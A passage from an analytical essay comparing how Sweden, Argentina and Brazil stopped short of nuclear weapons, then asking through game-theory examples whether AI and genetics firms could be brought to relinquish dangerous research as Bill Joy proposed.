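Denel, which had taken over former Armscor sites, ran the Circle factory and the new plant as commercial businesses. Some of the weapons staff may have found work there, but the business was smaller than its planners had hoped. Some AEC scientists had left the programme years earlier, discouraged after Armscor took over most of the work. The staff and scientists all kept their skills, and in 1993 parliament made it a crime for South African citizens to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to deliver them.

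## Why did Sweden, Brazil and Argentina stop short of a bomb?

Sweden, Brazil and Argentina never built a nuclear weapon, so they had less to give up than South Africa did. Sweden spent more than twenty years preparing to make about 100 small weapons for battlefield use, but its government never decided to build them. Argentina and Brazil built plants that could have led to fissile material for weapons, and kept them closed to international inspectors. In all three countries, many of the plants and scientists also served a civilian nuclear industry. These cases are therefore closer than the American or South African ones to the dual-use research that worried Joy.

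### One reactor for two purposes

Within weeks of the atomic bombing of Japan in August 1945, Swedish military leaders asked the new defence research agency, FOA, to report on the weapon. Sweden's nuclear regulator later wanted to show the IAEA that all weapons work had ended, so the historian Thomas Jonter studied FOA's declassified archives on its behalf. In *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), he found that FOA mainly studied protection against nuclear attack, but from the start also looked into making a weapon.

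According to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019), FOA was optimistic in its first report on the subject, in 1948. Sweden had good scientists and large but low-grade uranium deposits. In 1947, the government had set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop nuclear power. Under a 1949 agreement, FOA took charge of weapons research, and the company was to build reactors and a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

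Heavy-water reactors could produce both electricity and plutonium for weapons. Most of the uranium in a typical reactor is uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium as it absorbs neutrons. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that a reactor filled with it needs enriched fuel. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, absorbs far fewer, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. Sweden could therefore mine its own fuel, without needing an enrichment plant or American supplies.

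But a weapons designer wants the fuel out of the reactor sooner than a power station operator does. The operator leaves it in for a long time to get more electricity out of it. Meanwhile a second form of plutonium builds up, which can set off the chain reaction in a bomb too early. In 1961 the supreme commander's staff calculated that the Ågesta reactor, then under construction near Stockholm, could produce 18 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for two weapons, if operators changed its fuel twice as often as usual.

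At that rate, 100 weapons would have taken 50 years. A second military study group, which reported in 1962, rejected Ågesta as too small and too costly to run, and chose a larger heavy-water reactor planned at Marviken. It expected the first weapon in 1972. It estimated that the programme would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, depending on the reactor and on whether aircraft, missiles or submarines carried the weapons. That was about 5 per cent of the defence budget if Sweden did the work between 1965 and 1975, and 2.7 per cent if the work took about five years longer. On the group's own figures, Sweden could have afforded the programme.

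### How cheap American fuel separated power from weapons

At the end of the 1950s the United States lowered the price of enriched uranium, which made light-water reactors much cheaper to run. These reactors use ordinary water, and weapons-grade plutonium is harder to obtain from their fuel. Buyers also had to promise not to use American uranium for weapons and to let Americans inspect it.

This upset the plans for Marviken. To save money, its planners now wanted to start the reactor on enriched uranium, which would have brought in American inspectors. The operators could have switched to Swedish uranium later, but only at great cost and with little hope of hiding it. Sweden also had only about 50 tons of heavy water free of inspection and needed 50 more, probably from Norway. The civilian industry did not expect to need a Swedish reprocessing plant before 1975, and in the meantime could use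 one that European countries were planning in Belgium.

Swedish scientists suspected that the Americans had cut the price for political reasons. One of them, Jan Rydberg, put this to Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who denied it. In 2001 Jonter wrote that the low price was "presumably" part of an American policy, adopted in 1960, of keeping Sweden from acquiring nuclear weapons. By 2019 he presented the motive as fact. Whatever the American motive, Swedish commanders recognised in 1965 that the civilian industry was developing without regard to their needs, so they would have to ask for a reactor of their own if they wanted plutonium.

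As long as a weapons programme could share the civilian reactors, ministers could put off a decision on the bomb at little cost. Once the sharing ended, keeping the option open meant spending money on work that had no civilian use.

### Parties, officers and American protection

Few people outside a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists knew of Sweden's plans until 1954, when the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons. The Conservatives supported him, and the Liberals were open to the idea. The governing Social Democrats were badly divided. Inga Thorsson, who led the party's women's federation, opposed the weapons outright, while Prime Minister Tage Erlander had long favoured them.

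Erlander dealt with the split by postponing the decision. In 1956 he told his party's board that the scientists did not yet know enough, and that a Swedish weapon might disrupt disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Two years later parliament allowed research on protection against nuclear weapons but not on their design.

FOA did not keep strictly to this limit. For two years from 1960, government directives forbade it to do research meant to produce the basic technical and economic information for manufacturing weapons. Yet in 1960 AB Atomenergi drew up plans for FOA that covered each step of plutonium production, the site and the cost. From 1962 the government stopped issuing the ban. A government investigator, Olof Forssberg, concluded in 1987 that FOA had never exceeded the limit. Jonter disagreed, although he allowed that FOA may have been acting for the supreme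 commander, whom the directives did not bind. He thought the government had used the term "protection research" largely to avoid criticism while the preparations continued.

The postponement gave FOA time, but opponents of the bomb gained more from it. In 1958, twenty-one writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a national campaign, and trade unions and temperance societies also publicly opposed the weapons. Forty per cent of Swedes favoured nuclear weapons in 1957 and 36 per cent opposed them. By 1965, 17 per cent were in favour and 69 per cent were against.

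Support weakened in the armed forces too. The other services expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, and some air force officers worried that the weapons would crowd out a new fighter aircraft. Many Swedish commanders also came to believe that the United States would protect Sweden, even though Sweden belonged to no alliance. In 1960 the American National Security Council decided to be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a response by NATO or the United Nations. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this decision, but the belief in American protection made it easier for officers and Conservatives to drop the idea of a Swedish weapon.

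Sweden depended on the United States for missiles as well as for this informal protection. It bought some missiles and built others under licence, which gave the United States another way to press it not to build a bomb. As with Nixon's decision on biological weapons, the Swedish military could give up one weapon partly because it thought another would deter the Soviet Union. Sweden, however, was relying on a weapon that belonged to a foreign government, which had promised nothing in public.

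Sweden's pursuit of a bomb effectively ended with the 1966 budget. FOA had asked for 6 million kronor for research that would shorten the path to a weapon. The government gave it half and restricted the money to other defence studies. In 1968 parliament accepted a defence bill stating that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. The government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 19 August that year and ratified it in January 1970.

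FOA ended its plutonium experiments by 1972 and decontaminated the laboratory. It had used only about 700 grams of plutonium in total, less than a tenth of what one planned weapon required. Some staff and equipment moved to materials research, and many of the scientists began advising Sweden's disarmament negotiators in Geneva. FOA continued to study how to protect people and equipment from nuclear explosions.

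Estimates of how close Sweden came to a bomb differ. The journalist Christer Larsson claimed that it could have made one within six months of a decision in 1965. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, put the time at a few years, which is more believable because Sweden still had no reprocessing plant and too little unrestricted heavy water. In his 2001 study, he argued that Sweden never had a nuclear weapons programme in the strict sense, because no government had decided to build a bomb. This is a reason for caution about long lists of abandoned nuclear programmes, such as Matthijs Maas's, since some of the countries on them may have given up a possibility they never chose to pursue.

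Jonter gave Erlander much of the credit for the outcome. Erlander delayed a decision until the public had turned against the bomb, and in 1961 he privately told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden less safe. But the delay might not have been enough if the civilian industry had stayed with heavy water. The industry had already turned to cheaper light-water reactors, so it lost little when the weapons plans ended. It built twelve of them, which came into service between 1972 and 1985.

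### Argentina and Brazil outside inspection

Argentina and Brazil had no comparable public debate when the sensitive work began, because both were under military rule. Both governments rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair, since it allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons. They accepted safeguards on plants and fuel they bought abroad, but not on everything they built themselves.

Argentina's power reactors, like Sweden's early ones, used heavy water and natural uranium. In 1978 Argentina's atomic energy commission secretly began work on an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. It also started a reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires. Officials announced the enrichment work in November 1983, a few weeks before the elected president Raúl Alfonsín took office. They said Argentina needed enriched fuel for research reactors and could no longer count on the United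 States, which had tightened its conditions for supplying it. A refusal to sell fuel gave Argentina, like South Africa, a reason to make its own.

Brazil ordered reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany in 1975, all under safeguards. Its armed forces then ran a second, secret programme to find their own routes to fissile material. The navy was the most successful. It developed centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall and leaves the gas at the centre richer in uranium-235. Repeating the process many times can produce fuel for a power station or submarine, or material for a bomb.

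In 1986 a Brazilian newspaper revealed that an air force base at Cachimbo, in the Amazon region, had a shaft about 300 metres deep that was suitable for an underground nuclear test. The Wilson Center counts this discovery as one of three crises between Brazil and Argentina, along with Argentina's enrichment announcement and an earlier dispute over the Itaipu dam on the Paraná river.

Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved while both were still under military rule. The military governments settled the dam dispute in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Argentina's last military president also told his Brazilian counterpart about the enrichment plant before making it public. Diplomats and nuclear scientists from the two countries therefore already knew one another when civilians took over, in Argentina in December 1983 and in Brazil in March 1985. Accounts of what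 followed usually credit the return to civilian rule and leave out this earlier improvement in relations.

The elected presidents showed each other their nuclear plants, which the generals had not done. Alfonsín and José Sarney of Brazil met at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1985, declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful and set up a joint working group. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu. Sarney told Alfonsín about the Brazilian navy's success with centrifuges before announcing it that September. In April 1988 Sarney received Alfonsín at the navy's enrichment centre at Iperó, and in November he visited the Ezeiza reprocessing site. They issued a declaration on nuclear policy at each of the four meetings.

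None of these visits required either country to stop anything, which probably made them easier to arrange. The presidents also had reasons to cooperate, since both countries were deep in debt and could hardly afford an arms race, and both wanted more control over their armed forces. According to *How Brazil and Argentina overcame their nuclear rivalry* (Stuenkel, 2015), secret diplomacy and trust-building measures led them to renounce peaceful nuclear explosions and develop a safeguards system. The renunciation mattered because a nuclear device for digging a canal works the same way as a bomb, and South Africa had begun its programme under the label of peaceful explosions.

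Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, went to Cachimbo in September 1990 and threw lime into the shaft to mark its closing. Days later he told the United Nations that Brazil rejected all nuclear explosions, even those for peaceful purposes. In November he and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, agreed on a common system for accounting for nuclear material. In July 1991 the two governments signed a treaty that limited them to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check compliance. That December the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that placed all nuclear material in both countries under safeguards, and it took effect in 1994. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

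### How neighbours inspect each other

ABACC's central rule is that inspectors from Argentina and Brazil check plants in each other's countries. The agency has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and a governing commission with two members from each country. Most of its inspectors are specialists who normally work for nuclear organisations at home and join ABACC for particular missions.

ABACC relies on the same kind of accounting that the IAEA used in South Africa. The national authority passes the plant operator's records to ABACC. If the plant is in Brazil, ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to compare the records with what they find. They count and weigh containers, take samples, and check the seals and cameras that guard the material between visits. Either government may suspend or end the treaty if the other seriously breaks it.

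The IAEA applies safeguards at the same plants, usually in joint inspections with ABACC. It can use ABACC's findings and share some equipment, but it has to reach its own conclusions. This guards against the risk that the two governments might go easy on each other, with each overlooking gaps in the other's accounts in the hope of the same favour.

Still, neighbours have advantages as inspectors. Argentine and Brazilian specialists understand each other's technology because they have built similar plants, and they have more reason than most foreigners to care about a mistake. A government that had rejected outside inspection as an insult could also accept it more easily from a country it would be inspecting in return. *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña* (Mallea, 2025) describes ABACC as the expression of a strategic alliance. Mallea is an Argentine diplomat, not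 a detached observer, but the agency has outlasted many changes of government in both countries.

Some disputes over secrecy continued under the arrangement. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende to hide their design from IAEA inspectors. Brazil and the IAEA then agreed on a way to check the uranium without inspectors fully seeing the machines.

### Had either country decided on a weapon?

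Scholars dispute whether Argentina had decided to build a weapon, and how close Brazil had come to that decision. In an older account, the two were rivals in an arms race that their civilian presidents stopped. That account is based on their secret plants, their refusal to join the treaty, their insistence on a right to peaceful nuclear explosions, and the shaft at Cachimbo in Brazil.

The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina-Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), which describes a meeting between researchers and former officials in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012, concludes instead that the two countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Spektor, one of the organisers, acknowledged in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (2015) that some Brazilian officers wanted a weapons programme some day, but he found that they never became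 dominant. The navy, which argued for nuclear-powered submarines and against weapons, won the struggle for money and authority over the nuclear programme.

This newer account has better sources than the older one. Spektor and his colleague Nicholas Wheeler interviewed the negotiators as a group for three days, using questions based on recently declassified documents, and published the result with Mallea in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*. A group interview makes it harder for one side to invent a story that the other knows is false. But the negotiators had an interest in remembering their countries as peaceful, and they may not have known what the air force was doing.

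There is little evidence that Argentina ever decided to build a bomb. It had plants that could have supported a weapons program, but no test site or weapon design has come to light. Brazil is harder to judge because it had a test shaft, which has few other plausible uses. Most likely, part of its armed forces was preparing for a bomb that no president had decided to build. If so, the two countries gave up less than the arms-race story suggests. They are a good example of rivals agreeing to open secret work to each other, but a weaker example of governments abandoning a weapon they wanted.

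### Sweden reopens the question

Sweden, once a leading advocate of disarmament, is again debating nuclear weapons. *Why Sweden needs the bomb* (The Spectator Australia, 2025) reports that in March 2025 an editorial in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* asked whether the country needed its own deterrent, perhaps with its Nordic neighbours. On 10 January 2026 the newspaper published an article whose headline called for a discussion of Swedish nuclear weapons. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, reports that an intense media debate followed.

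The January article argued that American policy had become unpredictable and that politics in France and Britain might also change for the worse. According to OSW, it also argued that Sweden should lead the discussion because of its civilian nuclear expertise, arms industry and experience of earlier weapons work. Later that month the economist Kirkegaard (2026) took up the call in *The time has sadly come for a Nordic nuclear weapon*.

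Sweden's government has moved towards relying on its allies' nuclear weapons rather than building its own. When Sweden applied to join NATO in 2022, Ulf Kristersson, then leader of the opposition, pledged to follow Norway and Denmark in keeping nuclear weapons out of the country in peacetime, according to CSIS's *Nordic Nukes*. As prime minister, he confirmed in January 2026 that he was holding talks with France and Britain, but told reporters that he saw no need for nuclear weapons in Sweden in peacetime (Breaking Defense, 2026).

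Sweden's defence minister, Pål Jonson, said in February that in wartime the government would consider any option that could secure the country's survival. Swedish law does not directly forbid hosting nuclear weapons, according to *Швеція допускає розміщення ядерної зброї на своїй території у воєнний час* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua based on one by Bloomberg.

Sweden has since joined nine other countries in a French plan to let nuclear-capable French aircraft operate from bases around Europe. France would keep full control of the weapons, according to Dagens PS's *Sverige kan bli kärnvapenkompis med en Putin-kramare*. In October the government announced that Swedish Gripen fighters would take part in NATO's annual nuclear exercise (Regeringskansliet, *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon*, 2026). But at an event in parliament in November, Tytti Erästö of SIPRI, a Stockholm peace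 research institute, argued that deterrence is unsustainable as a security strategy (SIPRI, 2026).

Swedish officers gave up the idea of a bomb in the 1960s partly because they believed the United States would protect Sweden. Doubts about that protection have now revived the idea, more than half a century after Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The three countries compared

| | Sweden | Argentina | Brazil |
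|---|---|---|---|
| **How far it got** | Detailed weapons research and a working heavy-water reactor, but no reprocessing plant | Enrichment plant and an unfinished reprocessing plant; no known weapon design | Working navy centrifuges and an air force test shaft |
| **Who decided** | Erlander's government and parliament, 1966–1968 | Presidents Alfonsín and Menem, 1985–1991 | Presidents Sarney and Collor, 1985–1991 |
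| **Stated reason** | Nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest | The programme was peaceful, and openness would build trust with Brazil | The programme was peaceful, and Brazil rejected even peaceful explosions |
| **Outside pressure** | American opposition, conditions on cheap uranium and dependence on American missiles | American limits on fuel and technology, which also encouraged Argentina to enrich its own uranium | American opposition to the West German deal and suppliers' limits on technology |
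| **What it kept** | Nuclear power stations and research on protection | Power stations, enrichment know-how and a business exporting research reactors, with customers including Egypt and Australia | Power stations, enrichment at Resende and a project to build a nuclear-powered submarine |

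## Would the reasons that moved states also move companies?

Most governments that took an interest in nuclear weapons never built any, so Sweden, Brazil and Argentina are more typical than South Africa. *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War* (Gibbons, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) counts more than thirty states that explored a weapons programme and only ten that built their own weapons. If companies respond to the same pressures as those governments, that record is encouraging for Joy's proposal. But several of those pressures were financial, and in a commercial field financial pressures mostly favour continuing the work.

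### Counting the states that stopped

The number of states that developed nuclear weapons is fairly firm, but counts of how many started vary. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation “Danger Zone”* (Herzog, 2020) uses a count by the researchers Müller and Schmidt, who listed 26 states that tried to develop nuclear weapons, or explored the possibility, without ever succeeding. Adding the ten that succeeded gives 36 states and a success rate of 28 per cent. Matthijs Maas's range of 31 to 38 programmes gives a rate of 26 to 32 per cent.

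Counts differ partly because scholars disagree about what a weapons effort is. Gibbons and colleagues wrote in one place that the thirty-odd states "explored" a programme and in another that they "initiated" one, which is a much stronger claim. Sweden, for example, explored the bomb without deciding to build it. Argentina is harder to classify. Singh and Way recorded it as pursuing nuclear weapons from 1978 to 1990, but the political scientist Jacques Hymans left it out because his own study had convinced him that Argentina never had a weapons project.

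Ariel Levite, a scholar and former Israeli nuclear official, thinks such mistakes are common. In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019), he writes that intelligence estimates and later studies were often too alarmist, and ascribed an intention to build weapons to governments that had little or no wish for them. A list based on equipment has the opposite weakness of ignoring intentions altogether. One such list, which Herzog criticised, includes 31 countries that could enrich uranium or extract plutonium at some time between 1939 and 2012, and a single small experimental plant was enough to put a country on it.

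It can even be unclear when a country counts as having acquired nuclear weapons. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but probably did not start manufacturing weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s, and Israel has never carried out a verified test. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons and sent them to Russia, so they may appear on a list of countries that gave up nuclear weapons but not on a list of countries that built them.

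These disputes can change the totals a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that half of Müller and Schmidt's 26 states never wanted the bomb. Then ten of 23 real efforts succeeded, or 43 per cent. Restraint would still be the more common outcome, but no longer by a wide margin.

Weapons efforts also became rarer. Müller and Schmidt found that 24 of the 58 states with sufficient economic means (41 per cent) engaged in nuclear weapons activities before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, compared with 13 of 83 (16 per cent) afterwards. The treaty probably contributed to the decline, but the second group may also have contained more states with no enemy that would make a bomb worth having.

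### Hedging and the American role

In the 1960s, forecasters expected dozens of nuclear-armed states. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite explained why they were wrong. Some governments reversed course and others held back from the start, but many did something in between, which he called nuclear hedging. A hedging government builds up the means to make a weapon and keeps the option open without going on to make one.

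In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) later separated hedging from latency, terms that other scholars often use interchangeably. They used latency only for cases where a country acquires the ability to build nuclear weapons unintentionally, through a civilian or other military programme. They placed a latent state more than two years from a weapon and a hedging state more than six months away. A state at the nuclear threshold, the most advanced form of hedging, could have a device within about three to six months of deciding to build one.

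A state that stops short of building a nuclear weapon can still get some of the benefits of having one. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways an unarmed state can use its nuclear programme to deter an enemy. It can threaten to build a weapon, threaten to strike back later with one, or leave the enemy unsure whether it already has one. So some of the governments counted as successes had kept part of what they wanted.

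Levite mainly credited the United States for the small number of nuclear states, because it created a political climate that encouraged governments to hold back. Gibbons and colleagues reviewed the research on how it did this. Bleek and Lorber found statistically that states with a security guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire their own weapons. Miller found that states vulnerable to American sanctions were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Solingen argued that governments hoping to join the world economy reject nuclear weapons because they would get in the way.

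Japan is the clearest example of a state restrained by a security guarantee. According to the Arms Control Association's review of *Seeking the Bomb*, by the political scientist Vipin Narang, Japan told the United States that it would go nuclear without an unequivocal American guarantee, and the United States acknowledged this. But alliances did not always have this effect. Britain and France both built weapons as members of NATO, so Debs and Monteiro's conclusion that states pursue the bomb only if they lack a reliable nuclear ally depends largely on what counts as "reliable". American pressure also sometimes backfired, as with South Africa and Argentina.

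Levite concluded that gaining time is the most important part of any strategy against the spread of nuclear weapons. Time helped in Sweden, where public opinion turned against the weapons while the prime minister delayed. But the time gained can run out. Levite had warned that some states might abandon restraint, and he and Dalton reported that several American allies now seem to be considering the nuclear threshold because they fear that the United States will withdraw its protection. Many South Korean politicians want their country to develop the capability to build weapons, and in June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law.

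### Why it is easier to stop if you can start again

Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, found that a country's chance of turning back does not simply fall as it gets closer to a bomb. They used a multistate model, which treats a country as being in one of several conditions, such as having no weapons programme, pursuing a weapon or possessing one. The model estimates separately how each factor affects the chance of each move between conditions, including moves backwards. The same factor can therefore make a country more likely to start a programme and more likely to abandon it later.

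Mattiacci and Jones found that countries with more nuclear latency, meaning the capacity to build nuclear weapons, were more likely to pursue and acquire them. Among countries with programmes, however, those with more latency were also more likely to give them up. Their explanation was that a government risks less by closing a programme it could rebuild cheaply. They also found that the international rules against nuclear weapons discouraged countries from starting programmes but made countries that already had one less likely to stop. One possible reason is that a government willing to start in spite of the rules is unusually determined.

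The explanation about restarting is plausible, but a statistical model can only show that latent states reverse course more often, not what their leaders were thinking. South Africa fits the explanation quite well, since it kept its weapons uranium and much of its expertise. Herzog's work suggests that the relationship may also change with the level of technology. In his preliminary analysis, the countries most likely to build weapons had a medium level of civilian nuclear capability, and those that had mastered more of the technology without building a weapon were unlikely to build one later.

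If Mattiacci and Jones are right, a government is more willing to stop a weapons program when it keeps the knowledge that would make it easy to resume. This counts against Joy's proposal that people forgo knowledge itself, and gives better support to a moratorium. A company that halts a line of research but keeps its staff, data and equipment loses some income, but it may lose its place in the industry for good if it destroys them. But its competitors can see that a company that keeps them could return, and may prepare for that instead of stopping too.

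### What would take the place of an ally?

For a company, the counterpart to military insecurity is the threat from competitors. A state that gave up the bomb could still rely on an ally's weapons for protection, but no ally can promise a company that it will keep its customers if it stops improving its product. The nearest equivalent is a rule that removes the threat by stopping competitors from improving their products too.

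Sanctions carry over better to companies. Companies depend on suppliers, investors and courts, and their governments can tax them, fine them or withdraw their licences. Few states were as exposed to American pressure as an ordinary company is to its own government. *Theory of Nuclear Reversal* argues that outsiders persuade a government to abandon its nuclear programme by combining rewards and penalties with the possibility of military force. A government can use milder versions of all three on a company, if it wants the company to stop.

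The analogy fails most clearly on economic integration. Herzog cited Miller's finding that civilian nuclear programmes seldom lead to a bomb, partly because a country that tried to build one could lose its foreign suppliers of fuel and equipment. The nuclear power industry was therefore a reason for restraint, as it had been in Sweden. In genetics or AI, the dangerous work may be part of the product or may lead to the next one. A company would then have to give up business to stop that work, whereas many governments protected business by renouncing the bomb.

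Reputation may affect both states and companies. Rublee, whom Gibbons and colleagues also discussed, argued that the treaty succeeded because states came under social pressure not to build weapons. Companies also care what customers and employees think of them, but it is hard to say how much revenue they would give up for a good reputation.

### What stopping costs

The weapons programmes in the earlier cases were cheap by the standards of a modern technology company. Even South Africa's whole nuclear arsenal officially cost about $200 million. None of these programmes had customers, so a government that closed one lost no income.

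Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each invest tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it in data centres for AI. Even allowing for inflation, one year's investment by any of them is dozens of times the official cost of the South African arsenal. The companies spend this money because they expect to earn it back. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already sell billions of dollars' worth of services a year.

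Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Auditors check the past spending that a listed company reports in its annual accounts, but they cannot audit its plans for next year. The revenue figures that privately held developers announce are usually unaudited too. Many are "annualised", meaning the company has multiplied a recent month's sales by twelve, which can overstate or understate what it will earn in a year. A developer may also lose money while its revenue grows.

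Even a company that is losing money has a lot to lose by stopping, because its investors have paid for profits they expect later. The data centres are a smaller obstacle than their cost suggests. Their owners have already spent the money and could use many of the machines for other computing, much as Fort Detrick's laboratories moved to cancer research. They could not so easily replace the income they expected from better AI.

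### Ten firms and a shared harm

A simple example shows why companies might continue even if they would all be better off stopping. Suppose ten companies each earn 10 by continuing a dangerous line of research. Each company that continues also causes harm of 20, spread evenly over all ten, so every company loses 2 for each one that continues. By continuing, a company earns 10 and adds 2 to its own losses, so it is 8 better off than if it had stopped, whatever the other nine do. All ten therefore continue, and each ends up with 10 minus 20, or −10, whereas each would have had 0 if they had all stopped.

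If a weapon has little military value, a government might pay 1 for the programme instead of earning 10. If it also bears 2 of the harm, it is 3 better off stopping, even if every other government continues. Nixon was in roughly this position on biological weapons, which explains why he could act without an agreement. Firms that earn money from the research need someone to change their incentives first, and there are three obvious ways to do that.

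| Arrangement | Gain to a firm from continuing instead of stopping | Result for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| **No intervention** | 8 | −10, because all continue |
| **Liability:** a firm pays the other nine the 18 of harm it causes them | −10 | 0, because all stop |
| **Binding rule:** a firm that continues can expect to pay a fine of 12 | −4 | 0, because all stop |
| **Payment:** an outsider pays 9 to each firm that stops | −1 | 9, because all stop |

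Liability works here even if courts award less than the full 18, as long as a firm expects to pay more than 8. But if victims can prove their case only two times in five, the expected payment falls to 7.2 and every firm continues. Liability also fails if a firm has too few assets. A firm with assets of 5 can lose no more than 5 in court, so continuing still leaves it 3 ahead. This weakness is serious for the dangers Joy described, because no company could compensate the victims of a global epidemic, and few people might survive to sue.

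A rule depends on detection in a similar way. If inspectors catch one violator in four, the fine has to exceed 32. The rule also has to reach most of the firms. If it binds nine and leaves out the tenth, the tenth earns 8 and each of the others loses 2. The nine are much better off than if each lost 10, but they may not tolerate a competitor that profits from their restraint.

A payment avoids the need to punish anyone, but someone has to provide the 90, and new firms might enter the field just to be paid to leave. The ten firms could raise the money themselves by contributing 9 each, which would leave them all at 0. But each would prefer to let the others pay, so they would probably need a government to collect the money.

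The example overstates firms' interest in restraint because it assumes that all of the harm falls on the firms that cause it. Suppose instead that the harm falls evenly on 100 parties, the ten firms and 90 members of the public. If all ten firms continue, each party loses 2. Each firm still makes 8, while the public loses a total of 180. These firms have no shared interest in stopping and would have good reason to oppose a rule. Whether AI developers or genetics companies would support restraint therefore depends partly on how much of the harm from a disaster they expect to suffer themselves.

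### Is relinquishment economic suicide?

Kurzweil opposed Joy on economic grounds. In an essay in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations". He argued that competition leaves them no choice but to pursue technologies that promise large gains.

For a firm acting alone, the example supports his claim, since stopping leaves it 8 worse off whatever the others do. But the claim does not follow for an industry that stops together. If all ten firms stop, each is 10 better off, because none loses ground to another and all avoid the harm. A company that fears being overtaken may still accept a rule, or even ask for one, if it believes the rule will bind its competitors.

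Companies also have reason to fear continuing. A firm that causes a disaster may face lawsuits, lose its customers and bring strict regulation on the whole industry. Some companies have withdrawn profitable products under such pressure. This answers Kurzweil only in part, because a company can lose no more than it owns, while the people it harms may lose much more. Fear of liability is likely to restrain a firm most when the damages would hurt it without exceeding what it could pay.

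States too have given up weapons they expected to give them an advantage, and neither the United States nor Sweden was ruined by it. But both had, or believed they had, other weapons to rely on, whereas a company built around one technology may have no other product. A large company that sells many things can more easily give one up, and so can a country with a varied economy. Kurzweil's claim is therefore weaker for nations than for specialised firms.

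His other argument is harder to answer. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that research on bioengineered treatments was over because somebody might misuse the technology. The ten-firm example leaves out the benefit to patients. Suppose that each firm's research is worth 15 to patients, on top of the 10 that the firm earns. The total benefit of 25 then exceeds the harm of 20. A firm that had to pay for all of the harm would still stop, because it would earn 10 and pay 20, and society would be 5 worse off for each firm that stopped. Liability and fines can therefore stop research whose benefits exceed its harm.

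The strength of both his arguments depends on how much people are asked to give up. Kurzweil was arguing against abandoning whole fields, and he accepted what he called "fine-grained relinquishment". He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists should not develop physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Such a limit would cost companies very little, because hardly anyone was selling such devices or planning to. Giving up a technique on which they had already built a business would cost them far more.

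## How many parties must agree to stop?

Nixon and de Klerk could each end a weapons programme by order, because nobody else in either country had the power to continue it. If one company stops a line of genetic research, other firms, universities and foreign laboratories can carry on, and investors can fund them. Joy's proposal therefore needed much wider consent than Nixon's decision. Joy wrote that the future would be much less dangerous "if we could agree, as a species" on what people wanted and where they were headed.

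### More's objection

The philosopher Max More was a leading figure in the Extropy Institute, which favoured using technology to overcome human limits. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment a utopian fantasy because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them medical and material benefits as well as military power. He credited Kurzweil with making the point first.

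Max More put the chance of a worldwide halt at practically zero. He thought a partial halt would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible developers and leave the technology to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster so that they could defend themselves.

But very few of those six billion people could have engineered a virus or built an intelligent machine, and a halt needs the agreement only of those who could, or of governments able to stop them. More also argued that the world had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but most of the states that explored a weapons programme never built a bomb.

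His worry about a partial halt is more serious. If the people who refuse to stop mostly copy the leaders, a halt by the leaders slows everyone down. But if they can finish the work alone, the leaders give up their advantage and get little safety in return.

### One in a hundred, five hundred times

Suppose n actors each decide independently whether to do something dangerous, and each does it with probability p. Each holds back with probability 1 − p, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

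| Number of actors | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.1% | 1% | 20% |
| **5** | 0.5% | 5% | 67% |
| **20** | 2% | 18% | 99% |
| **100** | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| **500** | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |

To keep the chance that any actor goes ahead to 5 per cent, five actors must each be about 99 per cent certain to hold back, and 500 actors about 99.99 per cent certain. But a small group can still be dangerous if its members are eager. Five actors who each have a 20 per cent chance of going ahead are more likely to produce at least one who does than 100 actors who each have a 1 per cent chance.

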